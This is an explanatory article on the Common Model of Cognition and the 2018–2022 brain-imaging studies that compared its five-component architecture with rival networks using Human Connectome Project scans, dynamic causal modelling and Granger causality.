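# The 2021 Human Connectome Study of the Common Model of Cognition by Stocco, Laird and Colleagues

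## What is the Common Model of Cognition, and how did it become a claim about the brain?

The Common Model of Cognition describes the parts a human-like mind needs and the routes by which they exchange information. Its five components are perception, action, working memory, procedural memory and declarative long-term memory. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed it in 2017, originally calling it the "Standard Model of the Mind". In 2021 the three of them, with the psychologist Andrea Stocco and three other colleagues, compared the model with brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of scans from healthy young adults. They reported that its pattern of connections fitted the data better than those of rival brain architectures. Ganeriwala et al. (2026), who build on the model in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, call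 it a high-level consensus framework and count the 2021 result as strong empirical support for it.

### Cognitive architectures and the 2017 proposal

A cognitive architecture is a theory, and usually also a computer program, that describes the parts of a mind that stay fixed as its knowledge changes and how those parts work together. Researchers can therefore use the same architecture to model both mental arithmetic and driving, adding different knowledge for each.

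Each of the three proposers had his own architecture. Laird, of the University of Michigan, built Soar with Rosenbloom and Allen Newell, and has continued to develop it as a basis for general-purpose AI agents. Lebiere, of Carnegie Mellon University, works on ACT-R, which psychologists use to model memory, learning and response times in laboratory experiments. Rosenbloom, of the University of Southern California, later developed Sigma, which rebuilds many of the same mechanisms on a probabilistic basis.

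In 2017 they argued that forty years of such work had converged on a shared set of assumptions, and that the field should write these down, much as physicists have a Standard Model of particles. Stocco, Laird and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Evidence from Neuroimaging Data for a Standard Model of the Mind*, attribute the convergence to lessons from building AI systems and robots, progress in cognitive psychology and advances in neuroscience. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it first appears, because Rosenbloom worked on two of the three architectures, and Soar and ACT-R were both developed at Carnegie Mellon. Stocco and his co-authors maintain, however, that one could make the same case from similar architectures beyond these three.

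*Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes the model as abstract, meaning that it does not have to run as a program, and as incomplete, because it includes only features that the community agrees are necessary. Besides a diagram of its components, the model includes sixteen assumptions about how they work.

### The five components and the cognitive cycle

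Working memory holds the current situation and goals, and most communication between the other components passes through it. Procedural memory stores skills as rules about what to do under which conditions. Declarative memory stores facts. The perception component takes in information, and the action component carries out movements.

The two long-term memories differ in their access to working memory, the model's hub. Procedural memory can examine and change everything in working memory, whereas declarative memory can reach only its own "buffer", the part of working memory that holds retrieval cues and retrieved facts. Perception and action have their own buffers too. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022) point out in *The Structured Mind at Rest* that one connection, between perception and action, bypasses working memory.

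*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) summarises how these parts produce behaviour through a repeating cognitive cycle. On each cycle, procedural memory tests the contents of working memory and selects a single action, which makes one or more changes to working memory.

Suppose a friend asks, "What is the capital of Australia?" Simplified a good deal, the exchange would run like this:

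1. Perception places the question in its buffer in working memory, next to the existing goal of keeping up the conversation.
2. Procedural memory finds a rule that fits: if there is a question to answer and no answer yet, look for one. The selected action writes a cue, "capital, Australia", into the declarative buffer.
3. Declarative memory uses the cue to retrieve a fact and returns "Canberra" to the same buffer.
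4. On a later cycle another rule fits: if the retrieved fact answers the question, say it. This action writes a command into the motor buffer.
5. The action component produces the word.

Declarative memory had access only to the cue, not to the friend, the conversation or the goal, and it could not start speech. Procedural memory contained no geography. Both read from and wrote to working memory, and procedural memory determined the order of events by selecting one action at a time.

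Items in memory also have numbers attached, which Laird and his co-authors call metadata. These include how recently the agent used a fact and how useful a rule has proved. They influence retrieval, so a person who hears about Sydney every week and Canberra once a year may well name Sydney when asked for Australia's capital. The agent also learns automatically as it works. It stores new facts, reinforcement learning adjusts the value of actions, and compilation can merge steps that regularly follow each other into one rule, so that a well-practised answer needs fewer cycles.

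### Objections from EPIC

The proposers presented their model at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in autumn 2017, and comments from scientists there led them to change its name. David Kieras, an advocate of the EPIC architecture for fast, skilled human performance, wrote one of the symposium papers, *EPIC Lessons for the Proposed Standard Model of the Mind*. He found the proposal broadly consistent with EPIC but complained that it left out several of EPIC's lessons and imposed constraints that the evidence did not justify.

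Kieras mainly objected to the rule of one action per cycle, which the proposers described as a serial bottleneck. He accepted that a cycle lasts about 50 milliseconds. But in EPIC, every rule whose conditions hold fires on the same cycle, which makes it easy to model people doing two things at once. He cited experiments in which people, given suitable instructions and enough training, performed two tasks together with no interference. He also conceded that the formal difference is small, since one could convert an EPIC model into a one-rule-at-a-time model by adding a rule for every combination that might fire together, though the result would have more rules and clumsier ones. He therefore asked for looser wording that would limit changes of state to the rate of the cycle but leave the number of rules contributing to each change up to the designers of each architecture.

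Kieras also wanted the proposers to drop the attentional bottleneck, the assumption that some mechanism limits how much perceptual information reaches working memory. He and his colleague Gregory Wakefield had modelled listeners who hear two voices at once and must respond to one. Their models passed everything the ear could separate to cognition, where rules selected the voice to respond to, and they accounted for almost all the variance in detailed data. In visual search, he argued, the limits of peripheral vision and the need to move the eyes explain what older theories attributed to attention. He also wanted the model to allow for a partly independent system that guides movements through space without step-by-step cognitive control.

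These objections to the account of processing are serious, but they do not affect the list of components or most of the connections. EPIC's evidence also comes from quick, practised tasks, and the architecture has no learning mechanism. Kieras also advised against tying the model's working memory to the working memory of psychology, a warning that bears more directly on the brain. He considered the term so broad that researchers use it for contradictory things. In EPIC, working memory is whatever store the rules need, and its visual and verbal contents behave quite differently.

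### From functions to brain regions

Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed their model as a functional account, not as a brain architecture. It specifies jobs and exchanges of information that either a brain or a computer could carry out. Sibert, Hake and colleagues (2021), who include all three proposers, explicitly acknowledge this in *The Role of The Basal Ganglia in the Human Cognitive Architecture*, and Wapstra, Ketola and colleagues (2022) call the model purely functional in *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*.

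Stocco and colleagues connected the model to the brain with an argument they made in 2018. Humans are the only species known to behave with general-purpose intelligence, so if the model is right about human-like minds, it must at least be right about the human mind, and the organisation of the human brain ought to reflect it to some degree. That seems fair, but testing it requires two further assumptions, that each component is located in a particular brain region and that the arrows in the model's diagram correspond to influence between those regions. A functional model could be correct even if both assumptions were false, for example if the brain spread one job over many regions.

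The evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly. When a region is active, more blood flows to it, and the scanner detects the accompanying change in blood oxygen. This change lags behind the neural activity by an amount that can differ from region to region. In the 2018 data, the scanners took one image of the brain every 1.5 or 2 seconds, long enough for 30 or 40 cognitive cycles, so the images can't show individual rules firing. Researchers can try to estimate which regions influence which others, which concerns the connections between the model's components rather than its cycle.

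Wapstra and colleagues give the mapping that the group has used:

| Component | Job | Brain area |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holds the current situation and goals | Prefrontal cortex |
| Procedural memory | Selects the next action | Basal ganglia, a set of nuclei deep in the brain |
| Declarative long-term memory | Stores and retrieves facts | Hippocampus and medial temporal lobe |
| Perception | Brings in information from the senses | Visual, auditory and other sensory cortex |
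| Action | Carries out movements | Motor cortex |

Stocco and colleagues thought this identification of components with regions was perhaps the least controversial part of their test. Few would disagree about motor and sensory cortex. The basal ganglia have a well-documented role in acquiring skills and selecting actions, and the hippocampus in forming lasting memories. For working memory, though, Stocco and colleagues relied on psychological research that ties the temporary holding and updating of information to the prefrontal cortex, an identification Kieras had cautioned against. Steffen and Sibert note in *Less Than the Sum of its Parts* that the signal from the basal ganglia is also hard to extract with fMRI, because these structures are small, deep, variable in position from one person to the next and prone to interference from blood vessels.

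### The two studies of 2018

Stocco, Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom ran the first test on four existing sets of scans, from 103 people in all. In the flanker task, 26 people reported the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. In the Stroop task, 28 people indicated the colour of a word that might name a different colour. Another 25 people received new instructions on every trial, combining simple operations such as arithmetic in ways they had mostly not practised. The last 24 solved Raven's matrices, puzzles with a missing figure that psychologists use to measure fluid reasoning.

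The researchers then compared three ways of connecting the same five regions using dynamic causal modelling, a method for scoring how well a network specified in advance explains fMRI data. In their Common Model network, the basal ganglia acted as a gate, regulating how strongly signals from other regions affected the prefrontal cortex. A "structural" network kept the general pathways of the diagram but had the basal ganglia act on the prefrontal cortex directly. In a "fully connected" network, every region exchanged signals with every other. This network represented the view that the brain has no fixed architecture and that the task alone determines the pattern.

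The Common Model network had the highest log-likelihood in all four tasks, leading the structural network by at least 124 and the fully connected one by at least 30. A lead of *d* corresponds to a Bayes factor of *e* to the power *d*, so even a lead of 30 means that the data are about ten trillion times more probable under the Common Model network than under its rival. Such scores grow with the amount of data, however, and they rank the networks without showing that any of them fits well. The fully connected network beat the structural one on the task with new instructions, which Stocco, Laird and colleagues took as a sign that no candidate had been hopeless from the start.

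The gated network outperformed the structural network every time, although the structural network, with its plain arrow from procedural to working memory, is arguably the more literal translation of the 2017 diagram. Stocco and colleagues justified the gate by two of the model's assumptions, that procedural knowledge provides global control and that its rules drive the cycle by modifying working memory. Wapstra and colleagues, however, regard both versions as compatible with the model in principle. The study thus favoured one reading of the Common Model over another at least as clearly as it favoured the Common Model over alternatives from outside it.

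In *Refining the Common Model of Cognition Through Large Neuroscience Data*, Steine-Hanson, Koh and Stocco (2018) also compared the gated and direct versions of the model. They presented the work in Prague in August, then in October in the opening session of a symposium that AAAI (2018) held under the model's new name. Sibert and her co-authors reported in 2021 that the gated version again fitted better, within a specific task. Sibert and colleagues (2022) describe the study as wider, covering response inhibition and problem solving, but that description better matches the four-task study. The narrower account is safer, and if it is right, the second study adds support for the gate but little evidence about how general the architecture is.

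Stocco and colleagues called their results preliminary. The two rival models they tested cover very little of the space of possible brain architectures, and none of the four tasks focused on long-term memory, decision-making or language. They asked for more competing networks and more varied tasks, and described the Human Connectome Project as perhaps the most exciting source of the data.

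## How did the 2021 study test the model, and what did it report?

For the larger test they had called for in 2018, Stocco, Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom worked with Catherine Sibert and two other colleagues. They took scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project and reduced each person's scans to five signals over time, one for each component of the Common Model. Then they compared several ways of connecting the five corresponding brain regions to see which best accounted for the signals.

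### The people and their tasks

The Human Connectome Project gathered brain scans and behavioural data from about 1,200 healthy adults aged 22 to 35, mostly between 2012 and 2015, and distributes them freely. It recruited twins and their siblings from roughly 300 families so that researchers could study how far brain circuits are inherited.

The Human Connectome Project data had two advantages over the 2018 collection for testing the Common Model. First, the same people did every task, nearly all of them in the same scanner, whereas in 2018 each task had its own group of people and the scans came from two makes of scanner. Differences between volunteers are therefore unlikely to explain why a network does well on one task and badly on another. Second, the scanner took an image every 0.72 seconds, at least twice as often as in 2018, though one image still spans about fourteen cognitive cycles.

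The project's battery has seven tasks. One of them only maps the motor areas, by having people tap their fingers, squeeze their toes or move their tongues. Sibert and colleagues (2021), who reanalysed 200 people from the project using the original study's procedures, left this task out and kept the other six. The project's own description of the tasks gives the details:

| Task | What people did | Comparison within the task |
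|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Watched a series of pictures and looked for repeats | Matching the picture two places back, against matching one fixed target |
| Gambling | Guessed whether a hidden number was above or below 5, for small wins and losses | Blocks of mostly wins, against blocks of mostly losses |
| Language | Heard a short fable and answered a question about its topic, or did sums | Answering, against passive listening |
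| Social cognition | Watched moving shapes and judged whether they were interacting | Interacting shapes, against random movement |
| Relational reasoning | Judged whether two pairs of objects differed in the same respect | Comparing the pairs, against simple matching |
| Emotion | Matched angry or fearful faces | Faces, against plain shapes |

All the comparisons except the last come from Sibert and colleagues, who list neutral faces as the baseline for the emotion task. In the project's protocol, however, people matched shapes in the baseline blocks. The six tasks, with two runs each, take about 42 minutes per person.

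Accounts of the 2021 study differ on how many tasks it used. Ororbia and Kelly (2021), in *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition*, give seven, while Wapstra and colleagues give six. Sibert and colleagues (2022) refer to six tasks in one place and list seven domains in another, with language and mathematics as separate entries. In the scanner, stories and arithmetic were alternating blocks of a single task, so the count of seven may come from splitting that task in two rather than from adding the motor task. This is a guess, but it fits all three accounts.

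The battery covered decision-making and language, two of the three things the 2018 authors had found missing from their own tasks, but it still lacked the third, a task focused on long-term memory. People must draw on stored knowledge to understand a fable or add fourteen and twelve, but none of the six tasks was designed to isolate the retrieval of facts. The evidence on the declarative component is therefore less direct than the evidence on perception or working memory.

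### From a scan to five signals

A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each with its own signal. The researchers had to choose which voxels would represent each component. They kept the group's earlier mapping of components to brain areas, but those areas are large and their exact position varies from person to person.

Sibert and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure, which they adopted from the original study. For each task, the researchers compared the whole group's brain activity with baseline and found the peak difference within each of the five areas. In each individual's brain, they then found the activation peak nearest to the group's peak and drew a sphere around it. They kept voxels inside the sphere that passed a very lenient threshold (*p* < .50), which did little more than remove those with no sign of a response. The remaining voxels formed a region of interest,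 a patch of brain whose signal represents one component.

All the regions were in the left hemisphere, because all the tasks activated it more strongly than the right. Wapstra and colleagues later used both hemispheres for every component except action. Sibert and colleagues (2022) point out that choosing regions by their activation peaks is biased against areas with a weak signal, such as the hippocampus. The 2021 regions for long-term memory were spread more widely over the medial temporal lobe.

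Finally, the researchers summarised the voxels of each region as one time course. They used the first principal component, the single curve that captures as much as possible of the variation the voxels share. A few voxels with unusual signals distort this curve less than they would a plain average. One run of the working-memory task has 405 images, so it yields five curves of 405 points each, one per region. The researchers tested every network in the comparison against the same five curves.

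### What each network predicts

Most analyses of connections in the brain start from the data and look for regions whose signals rise and fall together. A correlation of that kind has no direction. Dynamic causal modelling instead calculates the signals that a proposed network would produce and compares them with the real ones. Sibert and colleagues (2022) give its central equation as

*dy/dt = Ay + Cx*

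The symbols have the following meanings:

- *y* is a list of five numbers, the current neural activity of the five regions.
- *dy/dt* is the rate at which each of those numbers is changing.
- *x* is a list of task inputs, each equal to 1 while it is on and 0 while it is off.
- *C* is a table of how strongly each input drives each region.
- *A* is a table of how strongly the regions drive one another. The number in row *i* and column *j* is the influence of region *j* on region *i*.

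The diagonal of *A* holds each region's influence on itself. *Effective connectivity analysis of response inhibition functional network* (2025), which uses the same method, includes these self-connections as well as the connections between regions. Self-connections are normally negative, so a region's activity decays when nothing sustains it.

The theories differ in *A*. Each theory's network diagram determines which entries of the table can be nonzero. The fitting procedure can then assign any plausible strength to those links, but it can't add a link that the diagram lacks.

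Two regions are enough to show the effect. Let *P* be the activity of a perception region and *W* that of a working-memory region. Both start at zero, both lose half their activity each second, and a picture on the screen adds 1 per second to *P*. In the "forward" network a link of strength 0.5 runs from perception to working memory, so the rows of *A* are (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, −0.5):

*dP/dt* = −0.5*P* + 1

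*dW/dt* = 0.5*P* − 0.5*W*

In the "backward" network the same link runs the other way, the rows are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), and the equations become:

*dP/dt* = −0.5*P* + 0.5*W* + 1

*dW/dt* = −0.5*W*

Working forward one second at a time, each new value is the old value plus its rate of change. (Real software uses finer steps.)

| Time | Forward: *P* | Forward: *W* | Backward: *P* | Backward: *W* |
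|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 s | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 s | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 4 s | 1.88 | 1.38 | 1.88 | 0 |

Both networks predict the same perceptual activity. The forward network predicts that working memory activity will follow after a delay, while the backward network predicts that working memory will remain inactive. If the real prefrontal signal rises after each picture, the backward network cannot reproduce it at any link strength, because *W* receives no input.

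The study also had a second input. All trials drove the perception region, and trials of the critical condition, such as matching the picture two places back, drove working memory as well. Stocco and colleagues had used the same scheme in 2018. They explained that the method does not represent difficulty, so the researcher must specify that some trials need more processing, and they considered it uncontroversial that these trials load working memory more heavily. If a hard trial also adds 1 per second to *W* in the example, then after three seconds the forward network has *P* at 1.75, as before, and *W* at 2.75. The backward network has *P* at 2.75 and *W* at 1.75. The networks now predict different activity in perception too, and only the backward network predicts that harder trials affect it.

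Sibert and colleagues (2021) confirm that the study assigned inputs the same way for all tasks, on the grounds that the critical conditions all demand more mental effort. This is plausible for the working-memory and reasoning tasks, but much less so for gambling, where people make the same guess in winning and losing blocks and the computer decides the outcome. Using one rule throughout did at least prevent the researchers from tailoring the inputs to each task.

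The equation describes neural activity, not the scanner's signal, so a second set of equations, which Wapstra and colleagues call the observational model, converts one into the other. These equations turn the predicted activity into a change in blood flow, then into changes in blood volume and in the amount of oxygen-depleted blood, and finally into a predicted signal. The method estimates the blood response separately for each region because the delays differ. The software compares the predicted signal with the recorded one, adjusts the strengths, and repeats this until the match stops improving. It does this separately for each person, task and network.

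### The rival networks

All the rival models had the same five regions as the Common Model but different links between them. Sibert and colleagues (2022) describe six rival models in two families, and say these were meant to represent the range of theories about the brain's architecture, not to reproduce any particular cognitive architecture in full.

In a hub-and-spoke network, one region exchanges signals with each of the others, which have no links among themselves. The three versions differ in the choice of hub:

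- the prefrontal cortex, which stands for working memory;
- the basal ganglia, for procedural memory, an idea that goes back to John Anderson, the creator of ACT-R;
- the temporal lobe, for long-term memory.

In a hierarchical network, signals pass through successive stages from perception to action, with each stage forming a more abstract representation than the last. Here the three versions differ in the position of the basal ganglia, and each position reflects existing work on what they do:

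- perception → basal ganglia → long-term memory → working memory → action, as in models of learning to categorise;
- perception → long-term memory → basal ganglia → working memory → action, as in models of memory retrieval;
- perception → long-term memory → working memory → basal ganglia → action, as in models of choosing a movement.

Wapstra and colleagues, who credit the comparison to a paper led by Sibert, count twelve rivals, six in each family. The smaller number is more likely to be right, because Sibert and colleagues name every network and the theory behind it, and Sibert co-wrote the 2021 study. Also, five regions allow only five choices of a single hub, so a sixth hub-and-spoke network would need some other variation, which Wapstra and colleagues do not mention.

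The Common Model is close to one of these rivals, the prefrontal hub. As Sibert and colleagues note, it is roughly a hub-and-spoke network centred on working memory, plus a direct link from perception to action. Its advantage over the prefrontal hub therefore depends on that one link, which is reasonable to find in tasks where people see or hear something and press a button, but is a small part of the theory. The comparison with the hierarchies involves much more of the wiring. The choice of inputs may also have affected that comparison, since in a strictly one-way chain the extra input to working memory could never reach perception or long-term memory, whereas in the Common Model it can reach every region.

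The procedural component is surprising because in 2018 the basal ganglia had performed best as a gate. Gating requires an additional term in the equation, and the equation that Sibert and colleagues give for this line of work has no such term. They also report 14 connection strengths for the Common Model network, which is the number it would have without gating: eight links to and from the hub, one from perception to action, and five self-connections. The 2021 study therefore appears to have modeled the procedural component with direct connections instead. If so, the result supports the general layout of the Common Model but is not evidence for or against gating.

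### Comparing the networks across 200 people

For each person, the method scores every network by its log evidence, which rises with how well the network fits the data and falls with the flexibility it needed to achieve that fit. Without this penalty for flexibility, the Common Model would have an automatic advantage over the prefrontal hub, because it has one more link than any hub-and-spoke rival.

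According to Sibert and colleagues (2022), the 2021 study combined the scores from different people using a random-effects comparison, which Stephan, Penny and colleagues had introduced to brain imaging in *Bayesian model selection for group studies* (2009). This method allows different networks to fit different people best, and estimates how common each network is in the population the people came from. A fixed-effects comparison adds up the scores over all the people. It assumes that the same network is correct for everyone, and a few unusual people can decide the outcome.

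In a hypothetical group of ten people, the data from nine favour the first of two networks by 2 points of log evidence each, a modest Bayes factor of about 7. The tenth person's data favour the second network by 30 points, perhaps because of a fault in the scan. Adding the scores puts the second network ahead by 12 points, a Bayes factor of more than 160,000, even though the data from nine of the ten people favour the first. The random-effects method initially gives both networks equal weight, calculates the probability that each person belongs to each network, and uses those probabilities to estimate the share of people each network best describes. The first network's share would be roughly four in five.

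That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only ten people, so the method also gives an exceedance probability. This is the probability that one network is the best fit for more people in the population than any other network in the comparison. In the example, it is about 99 per cent for the first network. People often confuse the two figures. An exceedance probability near 100 per cent means that the leading network is almost certainly the most common best fit, but with several candidates it may not be the best fit for a majority of people.

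The random-effects method is a slightly odd way to test a model of the architecture that all human minds share, since if everyone shares one architecture, nobody should follow a rival model. Sibert and colleagues made this point, and for that reason they used summed scores as their main measure in both 2021 and 2022. But the random-effects method is safer, because a few extreme cases can't decide the result. Stephan and colleagues found it considerably more robust to outliers than the alternatives, on both simulated and real data. Both methods assume that the participants are independent of one another, so any siblings among the 200 would make the sample somewhat less informative than its size suggests.

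### The result

The Common Model ranked first, and Ganeriwala et al. quote the 2021 paper as saying that it "vastly outperforms all other architectures". Wapstra and colleagues report that it did so in each of the six tasks, from judging faces to doing sums. This breadth is the most impressive part of the finding, because a network designed around one kind of task might be expected to rank first only on that kind. The Common Model's diagram was drawn in 2017 from software architectures, without being fitted to these scans. As in 2018, though, the result only ranks the architectures against one another and doesn't show how well any of them fits the data.

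The fitted strengths can also be used to check whether the tasks used the network in a similar way. The researchers fixed only the pattern of links and estimated the strengths separately for each task, so the strengths could have differed widely. Sibert and colleagues (2022) correlated the 14 average strengths from the 2021 study between tasks. The mean correlation was 0.84, but the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.90, so the strengths for at least one pair of tasks were almost uncorrelated. The links from working memory to the other regions were characteristically positive, meaning that activity in the working memory region tended to raise activity in the others.

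## Do later analyses point the same way?

Most later analyses support the general layout of the Common Model, with working memory as a hub. Their results differ more on how procedural memory acts on that hub, and some suggest that the model needs more than five components.

### The brain at rest

If the model describes a fixed architecture, the brain should keep the same layout when it has no task to do. Sibert and colleagues tested this in 2022 with resting scans of 168 people from the Human Connectome Project. Each person lay in the scanner with their eyes open for two 14-minute runs on different days. The researchers compared the Common Model network with the same six alternatives as in the 2021 study.

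Without a task, there are no activation peaks to show where the regions lie, so the researchers used NeuroSynth, which pools the results of thousands of published brain-imaging studies. They searched for one term per component ("visual", "motor", "WM", "learning" and "LTM") and chose thresholds that gave the largest possible regions without overlap. The resulting regions differed somewhat from those of 2021. For instance, they were no longer confined to the left hemisphere, and the region for declarative memory lay strictly within the hippocampus.

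Dynamic causal modelling also needs inputs to set the network going, and a resting scan has no on-screen stimuli to supply them. Because the resting brain's activity rises and falls slowly, the researchers built eight artificial inputs that switched on and off in cycles of 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 seconds, with two inputs per cycle length, a quarter of a cycle apart. They let every input drive every region. This made it harder for any network to stand out, because the inputs could account for much of the activity, leaving less for the links between regions to explain.

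The Common Model still came first, with a Bayes factor above 10^250 against each rival, which the researchers called overwhelming. When they repeated the analysis with the random-effects method, however, its exceedance probability was 96.4 per cent, which is good but not overwhelming.

The two figures differ so much because a group's Bayes factor is the product of its members' factors. If all 168 people had the same factor, a group factor of 10^250 would mean 10^(250/168), or about 31, for each person. That is "strong" evidence on the scale that Sibert and colleagues cite, where "strong" means above 20 and "very strong" means above 150. Each person had two runs, so the factor per run would be only about 5.5.

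A good many people must have fitted one of the rivals better, though, because the exceedance probability would have been practically 100 per cent if each person's data had favoured the Common Model by a factor of 31. If only two of the seven networks fitted anyone best, a split of about 96 people to 72 in the Common Model's favour would give an exceedance probability close to the reported one. So would a split in which the Common Model fitted 50 people best, its nearest rival 34, and the other five networks the remaining 84. At rest, the Common Model was therefore probably the best fit for more people than any rival was, but it is unlikely to have been the best fit for more than about three in five.

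The connection strengths are more persuasive. The strengths at rest had a mean correlation of 0.83 with those from the tasks, almost the same as the mean of 0.84 between one task and another. When Sibert and colleagues plotted all the correlations as a map, rest was closer to the other tasks than the working-memory task was. A correlation over 14 numbers is a coarse measure, but on this evidence the brain does not use the network in a special way at rest.

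Sibert and colleagues also argued that the slow waves are not just noise from blood flow, because such noise should affect all five regions alike, whereas the fitted effects differed from region to region. The review *Toward an integrative neurovascular framework for studying brain networks* weakens this argument. It describes slow oscillations that start outside the brain, arrive through the carotid arteries and spread through the brain's blood vessels. Such an oscillation could reach different regions at different times, and so have a different fitted effect in each.

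### Networks inferred from the data

In all of these comparisons the researchers chose the candidate networks, so they could not have discovered a better one that they had not included. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, instead used Granger causality to infer a network from the earlier study's task scans.

Signal *A* "Granger-causes" signal *B* if the past of both signals predicts *B* better than the past of *B* alone. In the simplest case, the analyst fits two equations, where *t* is the current image and *t* − 1 the one before it:

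*B*(*t*) = *bB*(*t* − 1) + error

*B*(*t*) = *bB*(*t* − 1) + *aA*(*t* − 1) + error

If including *A* reliably reduces the errors, the analyst draws an arrow from *A* to *B*. The analyst swaps the two signals to test for an arrow in the other direction.

The network that Hake and her co-authors obtained shares many connections with the Common Model, and Sibert and colleagues report that the Common Model was the architecture most similar to it. The journal version, published in 2022, adds that the data suggested important extra connections, probably related to episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. Some overlap would occur by chance. Five regions allow 20 one-way links, of which the Common Model uses nine, so a random network with nine links would share about four of them.

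A more serious objection is that Granger causality depends on timing, and fMRI measures the timing of changes in the blood rather than of neural activity. If region *A* lies near a large artery and region *B* near a vein further downstream, a slow change in the blood, unrelated to neural activity, can reach *B* a second or two after *A*. The past signal in *A* then helps to predict the signal in *B*, and the analyst infers that *A* influences *B* even though the two regions may never have communicated.

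Webb, Ferguson and colleagues (2013), in *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy*, found that Granger causality across the whole brain tended to run from where the main arteries enter the brain to areas near large veins and at the brain's edge. They analysed resting scans of 1,240 people aged 7 to 40, measuring Granger causality in both directions between 264 important network sites and 7,266 small regions covering the grey matter. The results were highly reproducible between two halves of the sample, but this is less reassuring than it would normally be because the directions followed the blood vessels. The effect was even stronger in the faster scans of the Human Connectome Project, and it appeared in each of the project's seven tasks, including the six used in the 2021 study.

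Wapstra and colleagues, from Stocco's own group, prefer dynamic causal modelling to Granger causality, partly because Granger causality copes less well with variable blood-response timing. The inferred network is therefore only modest support for the Common Model, though the method could have produced a quite different network.

A separate team at the University of Minnesota worked out the direction of links between brain regions without using timing. Rawls, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2022), in *The resting-state causal human connectome is characterized by hub connectivity*, used resting scans of 442 unrelated people from the Human Connectome Project and divided the cortex into 360 regions. For each person, they first searched for the sparsest set of direct links that explained the data, then used the lopsided distribution of the signals to determine each link's direction. If *A* drives *B*,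 an extreme value of *A* tends to come with a large but less extreme value of *B*, whereas *B* can be extreme for reasons unrelated to *A*.

Only about 2 per cent of the possible links survived, and they converged on a few hubs. The most central was the frontoparietal network, which supports working memory and deliberate control. It sent about as many links as it received. When Rawls and colleagues simulated deleting networks one at a time, removing the frontoparietal network reduced communication efficiency fastest. This fits a model with working memory at its centre, although the Common Model's working-memory region is prefrontal and the frontoparietal network also includes parietal cortex.

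Other findings fit the Common Model less well. The dorsal attention network, which directs attention to what matters in a scene, was nearly as central and lay between vision and the frontoparietal network, but the model has no component for it. The analysis also left out the basal ganglia and hippocampus, and it could not detect when two regions directly influence each other. Under the Common Model, working memory has this two-way relationship with most of the other components.

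Results depend heavily on the method. When Rawls and colleagues built networks from ordinary correlations in the same scans, the hubs moved to sensory and motor cortex. Even methods that estimate direction can disagree. Rawls and colleagues found that visual networks mainly send signals, whereas *Whole-brain causal discovery using fMRI* reports that at rest the strongest influence runs from attention networks to sensory and motor ones, with vision as the main receiver. The Common Model has arrows both to and from perception, so it is compatible with either result and neither tests it strongly.

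### How do the basal ganglia act on working memory?

In 2018, the model performed best when the basal ganglia gated signals entering the prefrontal cortex, but the main comparison in 2021 seems to have used direct links. Sibert and colleagues examined this choice in their 2021 reanalysis of the six tasks.

To represent a gate, they needed an extra term in the equation for neural activity. Leaving out a further term for effects of the task on the links, it becomes:

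*dy/dt = Ay + Cx + Σ yⱼDⱼy*

Each table *Dⱼ* gives the effect of region *j* on the links between other regions. Let *P* be activity in perception and *G* activity in the basal ganglia. In a direct version, the two might add 0.2*P* + 0.3*G* to the rate of change of activity in working memory. In a modulatory version, the basal ganglia change the strength of the link from perception to working memory, and the contribution becomes (0.2 + 0.3*G*)*P*.

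| Perception (*P*) | Basal ganglia (*G*) | Direct contribution | Modulatory contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In the direct version, active basal ganglia still affect working memory when perception is inactive. In the modulatory version, they change how strongly perception affects working memory, so they have no effect when perception is inactive and a larger effect when it is highly active.

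Sibert and colleagues compared the direct and modulatory versions with a mixed version that had both kinds of connection. The mixed version performed best in all six tasks, by more than its extra parameters could explain (*p* < .0001 in every comparison). The direct version generally came second, but in the social task the modulatory version did much better than the direct one and almost as well as the mixed one. The modulatory version's clear lead over the direct version in the 2018 four-task study therefore does not extend to most of these tasks. The 2018 study did not include a mixed version.

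The researchers concluded that the basal ganglia adapt to the task. They pointed to an earlier theory by Stocco, Lebiere and John Anderson, in which the basal ganglia at first route information to the prefrontal cortex and, with practice, learn to act on it directly. The theory predicts that the basal ganglia's influence will shift from modulatory to direct as people get used to a task. The group suggested looking for this shift in the same scans.

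Wapstra and colleagues then applied the model to Parkinson's disease, in which the basal ganglia lose much of their supply of dopamine. They scanned 70 patients and 41 healthy people of similar age at rest, and used the same eight slow inputs in the model. The modulatory version fit better than the direct one, with a log Bayes factor of 100 across all 111 people. That averages 0.9 per person, a Bayes factor of about 2.5, so the average person's data favored the modulatory version only weakly. They did not test a mixed version, so their result doesn't contradict the one from 2021. They describe a reanalysis led by Sibert as preliminary evidence that the modulatory version fits healthy young adults better than the direct one. In the published comparison, it fit better on the social task but not in general.

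Wapstra and colleagues had predicted that gating would be weaker in the patients, because a lack of dopamine makes the basal ganglia more reluctant to let signals through. They reported the opposite, stronger modulation in patients. But their estimates can be read in another way:

| Link that the basal ganglia modulate | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory to working memory | 0.24 | −3.84 |
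| Perception to working memory | −1.59 | −2.39 |

Both effects are smaller in size in the patients, and the first is close to zero. The patients' values are higher only in the sense that −1.59 is higher than −2.39. The prediction came true if "weaker" means that the basal ganglia have less effect on the link in either direction, but it failed if "weaker" means a lower number, as the researchers defined it. Medication makes both readings uncertain. Of the 67 patients whose drugs the researchers list, 62 were taking medicines that replace or imitate dopamine, and the researchers suggest this as an explanation for the unexpected direction.

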